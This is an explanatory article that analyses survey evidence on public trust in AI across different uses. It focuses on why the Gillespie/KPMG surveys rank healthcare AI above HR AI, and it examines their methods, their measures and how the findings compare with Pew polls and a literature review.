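# How public trust in AI differs between healthcare, human resources and other uses

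## How the surveys measure trust in particular uses of AI

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) varies with how it is used. A person may be content for a doctor to use software that reads scans but object when a manager uses software that ranks job applicants. Much of the international evidence on such differences comes from surveys that Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management at the University of Melbourne, has run with the professional services firm KPMG. The central survey, *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023), found that people were most willing to trust AI in medical diagnosis and treatment and least willing to trust it in hiring and promotion. The meaning of this ranking depends on how the researchers worded the question.

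### The research programme

The programme started at the University of Queensland, where the Business School and KPMG Australia had set up a Chair in Organisational Trust with Gillespie as its first holder. Gillespie has since moved to the University of Melbourne, where the new post also includes research with KPMG Australia (University of Melbourne, *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie*). The University of Queensland's project page for the 2023 report, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, says the work was funded by an Australian Government grant and the grant behind the KPMG chair. It lists five KPMG advisers and credits the university team with the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. KPMG International joined the funders for the latest round, and Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, again state that the university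 researchers worked independently.

KPMG advises organisations on adopting AI, so it benefits commercially from a report urging them to earn public trust, and there is reason to read its recommendations with some care. There is less reason to doubt the ranking of uses, since the firm has no obvious stake in whether people trust AI more in healthcare than in human resources.

Most of the reports are dated the year after their surveys began. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020) reports the first survey, of 2,575 Australians in June and July 2020. The "2020 survey" here means the wider study of Australia, Canada, Germany, the UK and the USA, published in 2021 and listed under that year in the 2025 report. The 2022 survey, published in 2023, covered 17,193 people in 17 countries. They answered in September and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT,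 although readers could assume from the publication date that they answered after it. The 2024 survey, published in 2025, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025.

### Sample and random allocation in 2022

The researchers chose countries that lead their regions in AI activity and readiness, including Estonia, Israel, Brazil and Japan. In each country they recruited about 1,000 adults from online panels of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, and matched the sample to the national population on age, gender and region. Because the national samples are about the same size, Estonia counts for about as much as India in any average over all respondents.

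The researchers then randomly assigned each respondent to one of five groups. Four groups answered questions about one application each, which the researchers call a use case: AI in healthcare, public security, human resources (HR), or the recommender systems that pick news and products for people. The fifth group answered questions about AI systems in general. Everyone first read a short description of their assigned use case, and the trust questions referred to it.

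Dividing 17,193 people among five use cases gives about 3,440 for each, or about 200 for each use case in each of the 17 countries. If the samples behaved like simple random ones, a percentage near 50 would have a margin of error of less than 2 points in a group of 3,440 and about 7 points in a group of 200. A 5-point gap between two uses is therefore reliable across all 17 countries together but could easily be due to chance within one country.

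Samples matched to the population on age, gender and region can still differ from it in other ways. In the emerging economies (Brazil, China, India and South Africa), the samples contain a larger share of highly educated people than the population does, and the University of Queensland reports that university graduates trust AI more than others. The survey therefore probably overstates trust in those four countries. The comparison between uses is less affected, because random allocation spreads the extra graduates evenly across the five groups. It would still be inaccurate if people with little schooling ranked the uses differently, and the samples include too few of them to test this well.

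### What respondents read

The 2024 survey asked about healthcare and HR again, and the 2025 report prints both descriptions. It describes healthcare AI as a system "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", inform the choice of treatment and predict health outcomes. The system compares a patient's symptoms, test and scan results, medical and family history, age, weight and gender with large datasets on many patients. Doctors use the result to inform their decisions.

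In the same report, HR AI helps select the most suitable job applicants, identifies employees who are likely to perform well and predicts who is most likely to quit. It collects worker characteristics, employee data and records of performance over time, and analyses which qualities are associated with performing well and staying in the job. Managers use the results to inform hiring and promotion decisions.

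In both cases a human makes the decision and the AI informs it. A low score for HR AI therefore doesn't measure trust in AI that hires and fires on its own, unless respondents read that into the text.

The other two applications in the 2022 survey were security AI and recommender AI. Police and security agencies use security AI to identify threats and suspicious or criminal behaviour, which requires information about people who are mostly under no suspicion and did not volunteer it. Companies use recommender AI to personalise news, social media and product suggestions, which relies on a record of what the person has looked at or bought before. The first Australian survey had covered a different set of applications: healthcare, policing, HR and financial investment.

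The question about AI in general mentioned no doctor, manager or police officer, so respondents could think of whatever AI came to mind. Their answers are therefore an odd baseline. In the first Australian survey, Lockey and colleagues found 31% willing to trust AI in general and 27% willing to trust the specific applications taken together. The general figure is useful as another point of comparison, but it is not the average of the figures for particular uses.

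### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

The researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. This can be a willingness to depend on the system's output or decisions (reliance) or to give it data about oneself (information sharing).

Perceived trustworthiness is the belief that a system is able, beneficial, safe and ethical. Scores for trustworthiness are usually higher than scores for trust, because trusting a system exposes a person to loss if it fails, while believing it is trustworthy does not. In the 2022 survey, the average across all 17 countries was 4.8 out of 7 for trustworthiness and 4.3 for reliance. Trustworthiness and trust are still closely related. Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 between them in the 2024 data (1 would be a perfect match), so each accounts for a little over 60% of the variation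 in the other.

Acceptance is how far a person accepts, approves of or embraces a use of AI. Accepting AI requires less than trusting it. Among Australians surveyed in 2020, 42% accepted AI, 16% approved of it, 7% embraced it and 28% only tolerated it, while only about a third were willing to trust it. Headlines that treat acceptance and trust as the same thing can make the same public look welcoming or wary, depending on which figure they report.

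### From eight answers to a percentage

The researchers measure trust with eight questions. One is how willing the respondent is to rely on information the system provides, and another is how willing they are to share information with it. Answers run from 1 ("completely unwilling") through 4 ("neither willing nor unwilling") to 7 ("completely willing"). The researchers average the eight answers and classify the respondent as unwilling to trust if the average is below 3.5, ambivalent if it is from 3.5 to 4.5, and willing if it is above 4.5.

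The cut-offs are sensible, but a single answer can change a person's category. Someone who gives four answers of "somewhat willing" (5) and four of "neither" (4) averages 4.5 and counts as ambivalent. Changing one more answer from 4 to 5 raises the average to 4.625, which counts as willing. The middle band also includes people with very different views. Someone who answers 4 throughout, perhaps because they have no opinion, counts as ambivalent. So does someone who is willing to rely on the system (four answers of 6) but unwilling to give it personal data (four answers of 2), though the label fits this person much better.

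Small differences in the average answer can noticeably change the percentages. Australians surveyed in 2020 averaged 3.7 for reliance and 3.5 for information sharing on a seven-point scale, and the shares unwilling were 40% and 45% respectively. When two uses of AI differ by several percentage points, the typical answers may still be very close.

To avoid making much of trifles, the researchers report a difference only if it passes two tests. Its p-value must be below 0.01: if the groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred times. With thousands of people in each group that is an easy test, and a gap of a tenth of a point between two uses can pass it. The second test concerns size. Omega-squared (ω²) estimates the share of all the variation in people's answers that goes with the group they belong to, and it must be at least 0.01, or 1%.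 In the standard formula,

ω² = (SS_between − (k − 1) × MS_within) / (SS_total + MS_within)

SS_total is the sum of the squared distances between each person's score and the overall average. SS_between is the same sum with each person's score replaced by their group's average. MS_within is the variance inside the groups, and k is the number of groups, here five. The subtraction removes the differences between groups that chance alone would create.

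A threshold of 1% is low, though it excludes the smallest differences. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is plausible on a seven-point scale. With an omega-squared of 0.01, average trust in the most and least trusted of five uses would differ by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points, and 99% of the variation would be among people who had read the same description. A difference can therefore meet the threshold even if the use case has only a minor influence on a person's trust compared with everything else about that person.

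### What the design can and cannot show

A major strength of the 2022 survey is that it assigned respondents to use cases at random. Apart from chance differences, the people asked about healthcare were therefore similar to those asked about HR in age, nationality, feelings about technology and other respects. If the healthcare group trusts AI more, the cause is the use case as respondents understood it, a causal conclusion that few opinion polls can support.

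The use cases differ in several ways. In the healthcare description, the patient stands to gain, a doctor decides, the data are medical and the stakes may be life or death. In the HR description, the employer stands to gain, a manager decides, the data are about performance, and the person being assessed may lose a job or promotion. Any of these differences could produce the gap in trust, as could regard for doctors. The wording also slightly favors healthcare. Respondents read that healthcare AI is used to "improve" diagnosis, which states a benefit as fact, while HR AI is used to predict who will quit, which few employees would see as a benefit to them. Separating the causes would take an experiment that varied one feature at a time, for instance by describing a diagnostic system that an insurer uses to set premiums, or a hiring system that a job-seeker uses to find openings.

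The eight questions also mean different things for different uses. A person who takes a product suggestion relies on the recommender directly. A patient relies on a doctor who has consulted the AI, and a job applicant is assessed by HR AI rather than relying on it in the ordinary sense. Information sharing also differs between uses. People routinely give medical details to doctors, as Gillespie and colleagues point out in the 2025 report, so part of the trust in healthcare AI may come from that habit.

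No respondent compared two uses, so the survey can show that one group trusted its use case more than another group trusted a different one, but not how many people would trust the first use but not the second. For example, if 45% of one group were willing to trust use A and 35% of another were willing to trust use B (invented figures), the share of people who would trust A but not B could be anywhere from 10% to 45%.

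People's stated willingness to trust AI can also differ from their behaviour. In the 2024 survey, 66% of respondents said they used AI tools regularly, yet 54% were wary of trusting AI. Only 18% of those who answered about healthcare AI and 21% of those who answered about HR AI reported any experience of it, so most were judging a system they knew mainly from the paragraph they had just read.

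## Trust in five uses of AI in the 2022 survey

In the 2022 survey, people were most willing to trust AI in healthcare and least willing to trust it in human resources, with ten percentage points between the two. Gillespie and colleagues' 2023 report gives these shares for the five randomly assigned groups:

| Use case | Willing to trust | Ambivalent | Unwilling to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare AI | 44% | 31% | 25% |
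| Security AI | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| AI in general | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Recommender AI | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| HR AI | 34% | 31% | 35% |

Fewer than half of the people in every group were willing to trust the AI they had read about. The University of Queensland's executive summary classifies 61% of all respondents as "wary", meaning ambivalent or unwilling to trust AI. By the same definition, 56% were wary of healthcare AI and 66% of HR AI. "Most trusted" and "least trusted" are therefore relative descriptions. Respondents asked about HR AI were split almost equally between willing, ambivalent and unwilling, and the unwilling outnumbered the willing by one percentage point.

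The gap looks even smaller in the average scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 4.3 for healthcare AI and 3.9 for HR AI, just above and just below the midpoint of 4. A person could raise their score by about the same 0.4 points by answering three of the eight trust questions one step higher. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a randomly chosen person from the healthcare group would score higher than one from the HR group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

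The use case matters, but in the same survey a person's age or country seems to be a better guide to how much they trust AI. The University of Queensland reports that 42% of Australian Millennials and Generation X trusted AI, compared with 25% of older Australians, and that trust was 15 percentage points higher among graduates than among people without a degree. Fewer than a quarter of people in Finland and Japan trusted AI, while most people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa did.

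Some of the differences in the ranking are too small to be reliable. Each group had about 3,440 people, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. Healthcare's 4-point lead over security exceeds that margin, but security and AI in general are only one point apart and could easily change places in another sample. HR and recommender AI are also within the margin on the share of people willing to trust them (34% and 36%). HR ranks last mainly because more people were unwilling to trust it (35%, compared with 30% for recommender AI).

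### Reliance and information sharing

The trust score combines willingness to rely on the AI with willingness to share information with it. In three of the five groups, more people were willing to rely on the AI than to share information with it. In the healthcare group, far more people were willing to share information than to rely on the AI, so its trust score reflects sharing more than reliance.

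| Use case | Willing to rely on it | Willing to share information | Sharing minus reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare AI | 38% | 50% | +12 points |
| Security AI | 46% | 37% | −9 points |
| AI in general | 44% | 37% | −7 points |
| Recommender AI | 42% | 32% | −10 points |
| HR AI | 36% | 36% | 0 points |

Healthcare AI scores 14 points higher than HR AI on information sharing but only 2 points higher on reliance, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Security AI (by 8 points), AI in general (by 6) and recommender AI (by 4) all score higher on reliance than healthcare AI, and none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance.

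The survey shows that people trust AI most in medical diagnosis only in the sense that they are more willing to give information to healthcare AI than to the other kinds. In willingness to depend on the AI's output, healthcare ranks fourth of the five uses and security ranks first.

HR AI ranked last overall because it was low on both reliance and willingness to share information. It had the lowest figure for reliance, but people were less willing to share information with recommender AI (32%) than with HR AI (36%). Recommender AI's higher figure for reliance partly offset its lower figure for sharing.

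The overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each part gets. The combined figure is only roughly a weighted average of the two percentages, but on that approximation, security AI would replace healthcare AI at the top if reliance made up more than about three-fifths of the total. Recommender AI would replace HR AI at the bottom if sharing made up more than three-fifths. Healthcare AI would stay ahead of HR AI under any weighting, though by as little as 2 points. Equal weights are reasonable because the researchers define trust as covering both kinds of willingness, but a hospital that wants to know whether patients will accept an AI-informed diagnosis would learn more from the reliance figure.

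The University of Queensland's public summary of the findings names healthcare as the most trusted use. It adds that people are generally more willing to rely on AI than to share information with it, "particularly" for recommender and security systems, which fits the 10-point and 9-point gaps in the table. The summary does not mention that in healthcare people are more willing to share information than to rely on AI. Across all five uses, willingness to rely exceeds willingness to share by an average of about 3 points, but the gap is 6.5 points when healthcare is excluded.

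### How far the ranking holds within countries

Gillespie and colleagues found that people trusted and accepted HR AI meaningfully less than other uses in only eight of the 17 countries. The samples are too small to show that people in the other nine trust it about as much as other uses.

Each country had about 200 people in each group. For two groups of that size and percentages near 50, the margin of error on the difference, at the usual 95% level, is

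1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.098

or roughly 10 percentage points. The same formula gives 2.4 points for the pooled groups of 3,440. Suppose that in one country 45% were willing to trust healthcare AI and 37% were willing to trust HR AI (invented figures). The true gap could plausibly be anything from 18 points in favour of healthcare to 2 points in favour of HR.

The gap between healthcare and HR in the pooled sample is 10 points, so a gap of typical size would only just be detectable in a single country. If average trust in healthcare AI were exactly 0.4 points higher than trust in HR AI in all 17 countries, again with a standard deviation of 1.5, a comparison of 200 people with 200 others would meet the researchers' threshold of p < 0.01 only a little more than half the time. The difference would be detected in about nine of the 17 countries, and chance would largely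 determine which nine.

This rough calculation differs from the report's own test, in which Gillespie and colleagues compared average scores, required a minimum effect size as well as a low p-value, and considered acceptance alongside trust. Samples from online panels may also be less precise than the formula assumes. Even so, a count of eight is close to what we would expect if the gap were the same in every country. It is also compatible with real differences between countries, including some where people have no particular objection to AI in HR. Larger national samples would be needed to tell these possibilities apart, and until then the pooled ranking is much safer to quote than any one country's.

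### Perceived trustworthiness and acceptance

People may be unwilling to trust a system because they doubt its quality, or because they think it works but do not want to be exposed to it. The survey's questions about perceived trustworthiness help separate these reasons. HR AI also scored lowest on perceived trustworthiness in most countries, so the reluctance to trust it goes together with a lower opinion of the technology.

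Respondents rated security and recommender AI lower on integrity than on ability. Ability covers whether a system produces accurate, reliable output and provides a useful service, while integrity covers whether it is safe, secure and fair and respects privacy. The University of Queensland reports the same pattern for AI as a whole.

They are also the two uses where people's willingness to rely on AI most exceeds their willingness to share data with it. This makes sense, because a person who thinks a police system is good at spotting threats but careless with privacy has reason to rely on its warnings and withhold their own data. However, two uses are too few to establish a rule, and HR AI, which has low trustworthiness scores, shows no such gap.

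As with trust, people accepted AI most in healthcare and least in HR. Accepting a use of AI requires less commitment than trusting it, so the researchers' demanding definition of trust doesn't fully explain why HR ranked last. Across the survey, 67% of people reported low to moderate acceptance of AI, and a third reported high acceptance.

### Comfort with AI at work

A separate set of questions in the 2022 survey asked how comfortable people were with particular uses of AI at work. Each person rated many uses, unlike in the main comparison, where each person answered about one. The shares who were comfortable included:

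| Use of AI at work | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the organisation's security | 67% |
| Helping with tasks | 65% |
| Recruitment | 48% |
| Evaluating performance | 47% |
| Monitoring employees | 41% |

The same people gave all the ratings, so differences between groups of respondents cannot explain the pattern. However, seeing the uses in a list encourages people to compare them, and someone who has just approved of AI for security may rate employee monitoring lower to make the contrast clear. People who read about a single use have nothing to compare it with. HR uses score poorly under both methods, which is reassuring because the methods have different flaws.

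The workplace questions also separate activities that the main comparison grouped together as HR AI. Respondents rated recruitment and performance evaluation almost equally, and monitoring employees 6 or 7 points lower. Two-thirds were comfortable with AI that monitors the organisation's security, so the lower rating does not reflect an objection to monitoring in general.

The comfort figures are higher than the trust figures. In the survey, 48% were comfortable with AI in recruitment, while 34% were willing to trust HR AI. These percentages come from different questions, and comfort, like acceptance, probably requires less of a person than trust does, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. Comparisons within each set are more informative. In the workplace questions, comfort with AI was 17 points lower for recruitment than for help with tasks.

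The University of Queensland summary reports that most people are "uncomfortable with or unsure about" AI in HR and people management. This is correct, since fewer than half were comfortable with any of the three HR uses, but it includes people who were undecided and does not mean that most people were uncomfortable. Respondents were more positive about AI at work overall. About half were willing to trust it, and 55% were comfortable with using it to automate or assist with tasks and to inform managers' decisions, so long as the purpose was not HR or people management.

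Australians were among the least comfortable. In the University of Queensland press release *Most Australians don't trust AI in the workplace* (2023), Gillespie said Australians most disliked the use of AI to monitor, evaluate and recruit employees, and were more open to AI that automates tasks or helps people finish their work. Only 40% of Australians trusted AI at work, and 43% believed their employer had practices to support its responsible use.

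Few of these respondents wanted to keep AI out of management altogether. When asked how managers and AI should share a decision, people generally preferred some AI involvement to a manager deciding alone, as long as the manager kept at least half of the decision. The HR AI in the main comparison already left the decision to managers, but only about a third of the people who read about it were willing to trust it. On this evidence, keeping a manager in charge is not enough for the public to trust HR AI, though it may be necessary.

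## Whether other surveys find the same pattern

Gillespie's team asked about trust in healthcare AI and HR AI in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and respondents trusted healthcare AI more each time. HR AI has trailed the other uses by varying amounts.

### From 2020 to 2022

All five countries in the 2020 survey took part again in 2022. According to the team's 2023 report, average trust in HR AI across the five countries rose from 3.5 to 3.8 on the seven-point scale, and trust in AI in general rose from 3.7 to 4.0. Trust in healthcare AI did not change meaningfully, so the gap between healthcare and HR narrowed.

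Chance is unlikely to explain why the gap narrowed. In 2022, about 1,000 people across the five countries answered questions about each use case. If the 2020 groups were about as large and individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, sampling error would seldom change an average by more than 0.13 points between the two surveys. But all five countries are wealthy and Western, and the gap may not have narrowed in Brazil or India.

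### The ranking in 2024

For the 2024 survey the researchers kept healthcare AI, HR AI and AI in general. They dropped security and recommender AI and added generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a user's prompts. They again assigned respondents to use cases at random, which gave each use case roughly 12,000 people, about three and a half times as many as in 2022. Gillespie and colleagues report these results (2022 figures in brackets):

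| Use case | Willing to trust | Ambivalent | Unwilling to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare AI | 52% (44%) | 18% (31%) | 30% (25%) |
| AI in general | 45% (39%) | 19% (34%) | 36% (27%) |
| Generative AI | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| HR AI | 42% (34%) | 19% (31%) | 39% (35%) |

HR AI is still the least trusted, and still 10 points behind healthcare AI, but it is no longer clearly below the other two uses. Trust averaged 4.3 for healthcare AI and between 3.9 and 4.0 for HR AI and the other two, and the researchers describe trust in those three as similar.

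Part of the reason is that the researchers used a stricter test in 2024. They raised the minimum effect size from 1% to 3% of the variation in people's answers, using partial eta-squared, which is closely related to omega-squared, and lowered the required p-value from 0.01 to 0.001. A difference that counted as meaningful in 2022 could therefore fail the test in 2024. With 12,000 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 1.3 percentage points, so the 2-point difference between generative AI and HR AI is probably real, though too small to matter much.

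Healthcare's lead is also small by the new standard. If individual scores again have a standard deviation of 1.5, the four averages imply that the use case accounts for only about 1% of the variation in trust. The lead is convincing because healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries.

Healthcare was the most trusted of the four uses in 42 countries, and another use came first in five. If people trusted all four equally, healthcare would come first by chance in about 12 countries. If every country had the same gaps as the pooled sample, healthcare would lead in about 43, because with only about 260 people per country, sampling error would occasionally put another use first. The result is therefore consistent with a similar lead almost everywhere, and the five exceptions may be due to sampling error.

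As in 2022, more people were willing to share information with healthcare AI (57%) than to rely on its output (48%), though the gap shrank from 12 points to 9.

Gillespie and colleagues report this difference "across applications". If they mean that people are more willing to share information with AI than to rely on it for every use, the pattern for AI in general has reversed, because in 2022 willingness to rely on it was 7 points higher than willingness to share. Opinion may have shifted, or the reversal may come from a change in the questions, since the trust scale had eight items in 2022 and seven in 2024.

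Gillespie and colleagues still presented the 2024 survey on their study page in June 2026, so these appear to be their latest figures.

### Why the percentages do not show a rise

Average trust in healthcare AI was 4.3 in both 2022 and 2024, although the share of people willing to trust it rose from 44% to 52%. The share unwilling to trust it also rose, from 25% to 30%. Both shares could rise because the ambivalent share fell from 31% to 18%. The ambivalent share fell by a similar amount for AI in general and for HR AI.

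Leaving out the ambivalent group removes most of the apparent change, and the small changes that remain go in different directions. Among the remaining respondents, the share willing to trust healthcare AI was 64% in 2022 and 63% in 2024. Over the same period, the share fell from 59% to 56% for AI in general and rose from 49% to 52% for HR AI.

The ambivalent group more likely shrank because the researchers changed how they sorted the answers than because people made up their minds. In 2022 they counted anyone with an average score from 3.5 to 4.5 as ambivalent. For 2024 they define the group as "neither willing nor unwilling", and their methods appendix gives no numerical boundaries. If the 2024 band was narrower, many mildly positive people would now count as willing and many mildly negative people as unwilling, even if their views hadn't changed.

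The 2022 data support this explanation. In the 2023 report, the shares of people willing to rely on healthcare AI, HR AI and AI in general average 39%. For the 2025 report, Gillespie and colleagues went back to the 2022 answers about the same three uses and put the share willing to rely on AI at 52%. Both figures describe answers given in 2022, so the 13-point difference cannot reflect a change in opinion. Some of it may come from the choice of questions, since the researchers recalculated their measures using only items that were the same or very similar in both surveys. Whatever the cause, percentages from the two reports are not directly comparable.

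The two surveys also covered different countries. Emerging economies, where trust is higher, made up four of the 17 countries in 2022 and 17 of the 47 in 2024. The national scores for 2024 average 4.06 across all 47 countries and 3.99 across the 17 that took part in 2022, so the new countries raised average trust by less than a tenth of a point. Without them, the 2024 average for healthcare AI might have been slightly below 4.3.

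### Falling reliance in the 17 repeated countries

A comparison over time is fair only if the countries, the uses of AI and the method of counting stay the same. Gillespie and colleagues make such a comparison for reliance, combining the answers about healthcare AI, HR AI and AI in general. They leave out generative AI because the 2022 survey had no questions about it.

On this measure, average reliance fell from 4.3 to 4.0, and the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. Reliance fell in 12 of the 17 countries, most steeply in Japan (from 43% to 21%) and Brazil (from 67% to 53%). Each survey drew a new sample, so these figures track the public as a whole and don't show how many individuals changed their views.

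The researchers break the decline down by country but not by use, so they don't show whether reliance on healthcare AI fell too. It seems to have fallen. If it had held steady while the average for the three uses fell by 0.3 points, reliance on each of the other two would have had to fall by about 0.45. That would probably have widened the gap in trust between healthcare AI and HR AI, but the gap was 0.4 points in 2022 and 0.3 or 0.4 in 2024. The 2024 gap comes from all 47 countries, so this is only an indication.

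The decline may also have cancelled the gains of 2020 to 2022. In the five Western countries from the 2020 survey, average reliance fell from about 4.1 in 2022 to 3.7 in 2024. This drop is larger than the earlier 0.3-point rise in trust in HR AI and AI in general, although trust and reliance are different measures.

### Pew's surveys in the United States

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has compared uses of AI independently of Gillespie and KPMG. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. The respondents came from a panel that Pew recruits by sampling home addresses at random, so nearly every adult has a chance to be selected. This makes the panel better for estimating national opinion than the online panels in the Gillespie surveys.

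Pew did not ask about trust. Respondents said whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in a series of activities, and the shares who wanted at least a small role included:

| Activity | AI should play at least a small role |
|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 70% |
| Developing new medicines | 66% |
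| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% |
| Providing mental health support | 46% |

About two-thirds of respondents wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

Pew's order partly matches that of the 2022 survey. Developing medicines comes 5 points ahead of identifying suspects, much as healthcare AI came 4 points ahead of security AI. But Pew's respondents were more open to AI in weather forecasting and in the search for financial crime than in medicine, and the Gillespie surveys did not cover those two uses. Healthcare AI is the most trusted of the few uses that Gillespie and colleagues asked about, but another use could well have come first on a longer list.

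Pew's two medical items, drug development and mental health support, are also 20 points apart, twice the gap between healthcare AI and HR AI in the 2022 and 2024 surveys. The items differ in how directly the AI deals with patients. Chemists use AI in a laboratory to help find a drug, and other people test the drug before anyone takes it. AI for mental health support deals with the person directly, and Pew's wording doesn't mention a therapist. The healthcare AI that Gillespie and colleagues describe falls between these two, because it analyses a patient's data but a doctor decides. High trust in it is therefore weak evidence that people would welcome AI that treats them without a doctor.

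Wanting AI to play a small role is also a weak form of approval. For each activity, no more than about a third of respondents wanted AI to play a big role. The 66% for medicines includes anyone who would let AI suggest compounds for chemists to test but do nothing else. That figure is therefore closer to a measure of acceptance than of trust, and comparing it with the 52% who were willing to trust healthcare AI would be misleading.

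Pew asked 687 people who rated AI's benefits to society as high to explain why in their own words. In the question-by-question results (Pew Research Center, 2025), 41% mentioned making people more efficient and 13% mentioned improvements to health, medicine and scientific research. Only a quarter of the public rates AI's benefits as high, so these respondents were among the people most favourable to AI. People may trust AI in medicine when a survey describes it to them but otherwise give it little thought.

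An earlier Pew survey found more open unease. According to the technology news site IT-Online, 37% of Americans thought using AI in health and medicine would make patients' records less secure, while 22% thought it would make them more secure. Only 13% expected AI to improve the relationship between patients and those who treat them. Pew asked about expected effects, so a person could have these worries and still be willing to trust a diagnosis informed by AI.

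Pew's respondents worried about their records, but people in the 2024 survey were more willing to give healthcare AI their information than to rely on its output. These results don't contradict each other, because Pew polled only Americans and the Gillespie surveys cover many countries. They suggest, though, that some patients share their data without much confidence that it will be safe.

General feeling about AI is a poor guide to any of these answers. *ICYMI* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026), a Pew round-up, reports that in June 2025 half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Two-thirds nevertheless saw a role for AI in developing medicines. *What the data says about Americans' views of artificial intelligence*, an older Pew overview reposted by the trade association America's Newspapers, found 52% more concerned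 than excited and also concluded that attitudes depend heavily on how and why people use AI.

### A review of 251 studies

In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. They report that people tend to support AI where they see it as adding to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis. People are more sceptical where they think AI replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties, as in security and surveillance.

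The favourable view of medical diagnosis agrees with the Gillespie surveys, but the scepticism about security is less consistent with other surveys. In the 2022 survey, security AI ranked second of five uses in overall trust and first in reliance, and most of Pew's respondents saw a role for AI in identifying suspects. Wording may explain some of the disagreement. The 2022 survey described security AI by its purpose, which makes the benefit clear, while a study of surveillance may draw attention to the people the police are watching.

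The review may not be fully independent of the Gillespie surveys, because its 251 items include public opinion surveys and industry reports as well as academic papers, and the 2023 report could be among them. The studies also measured different things. Biały and colleagues note that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, and that only about 10% of the papers focus specifically on trust. The studies' agreement shows that opinion of medical AI is fairly favourable on many measures, but it can't confirm a 10-point gap in willingness to trust.

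Hiring receives much less attention. Biały and colleagues count 26 studies of healthcare, 29 of security and 10 of business, but list no separate category for human resources. This may be partly because they searched for phrases such as "public attitudes" and "public perception", which could easily be missing from a study of how job applicants react to automated screening.

Pew's published list of activities from June 2025 doesn't include hiring either. Gillespie and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey on AI and the future of work and a UK survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, but as evidence about job losses and regulation, not about which uses people trust. Other surveys therefore give reasonably good support for the favourable view of medical AI, at least where it assists a professional, but the evidence for the low ranking of HR AI comes mainly from the team's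 own surveys.

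## Why trust depends on the use, and how well the explanations hold

Gillespie's team offers three reasons why people trust AI more in healthcare than in human resources. Patients benefit directly from better diagnosis and treatment, most people trust doctors, and patients already routinely give doctors personal information. The researchers present these as interpretations, writing in the 2025 report that healthcare's lead "likely reflects" the direct benefit and the trust in medical professionals. They did not test, in that report or the 2023 one, whether either factor explains the gap between uses.

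### Direct benefits

People may trust healthcare AI more than HR AI because it can improve their own treatment, while HR AI mainly serves the employer. Respondents' ratings partly support this explanation. In the 2022 survey, people in many countries rated the benefits of HR AI lower than those of other uses, and in several countries fewer people thought its benefits outweighed its risks. But someone who dislikes the idea of software assessing them may rate its benefits low for that reason. A survey that measures trust and perceived benefits at the same time can't show which came first.

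The benefit questions are also broad. In the 2024 survey, the list of possible benefits included efficiency, innovation and lower costs, which would benefit a hospital or an employer at least as much as the person the AI assesses. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people expect to benefit themselves. Another question, about how benefits and risks compare "for you personally", measures this more directly. Across all uses, 42% of people said the benefits outweighed the risks and 32% said the reverse.

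The other uses in the 2022 survey fit the explanation badly. Recommender AI can help users directly by finding something they want to watch or buy, yet it ranked fourth of five for trust. Security AI ranked second, although few people could name a benefit they had personally received from it.

Another problem for the direct-benefit explanation is that more precise diagnosis should make people more willing to rely on the AI's conclusions, but healthcare's lead over HR in 2022 came almost entirely from willingness to share information. Direct benefit may still explain part of the lead, since patients who expect better treatment have a reason to share their data. But it would have to work mainly by making people more willing to share, and the researchers' wording about precision doesn't suggest that.

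### Doctors, hospitals and other institutions

People who trust their doctor may extend that trust to the doctor's tools. Biały and colleagues similarly suggest in their review that trust in diagnostic AI may come from trust in the healthcare system as well as from a belief that the AI is accurate. In the 2025 report, Gillespie and colleagues say that trust can also depend on people's confidence in the organisation deploying the AI.

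They asked how much confidence people had in five kinds of institution to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public. These are the shares with moderate or high confidence:

| Institution | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 85% | 88% |
| Healthcare institutions | 78% | 80% |
| Big technology companies | 64% | 84% |
| Commercial organisations | 60% | 75% |
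| Government | 58% | 65% |

In advanced economies, the figures fit the explanation well: confidence in healthcare institutions is 18 points higher than in commercial organisations, the category nearest to a typical private employer. In emerging economies, the difference is only 5 points, and people have slightly more confidence in big technology companies than in healthcare institutions. Neither figure measures confidence in employers specifically. The report's examples of commercial organisations are retailers and banks, which people may judge as customers rather than as staff.

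Comparing advanced and emerging economies could help test the two explanations. If people trust healthcare AI more than HR AI because of their confidence in institutions, healthcare AI's lead should be much larger in advanced economies. The lead could well be larger in emerging economies if it comes from direct benefit, since AI could help people there who have little access to medical professionals, as Gillespie and colleagues point out. The researchers chart trust in each use for every country but don't test either prediction. Healthcare AI was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries, so it must have come first in at least 12 of the 17 emerging economies. A 5-point difference in confidence looks too small to explain that on its own, though the average may hide large differences between countries.

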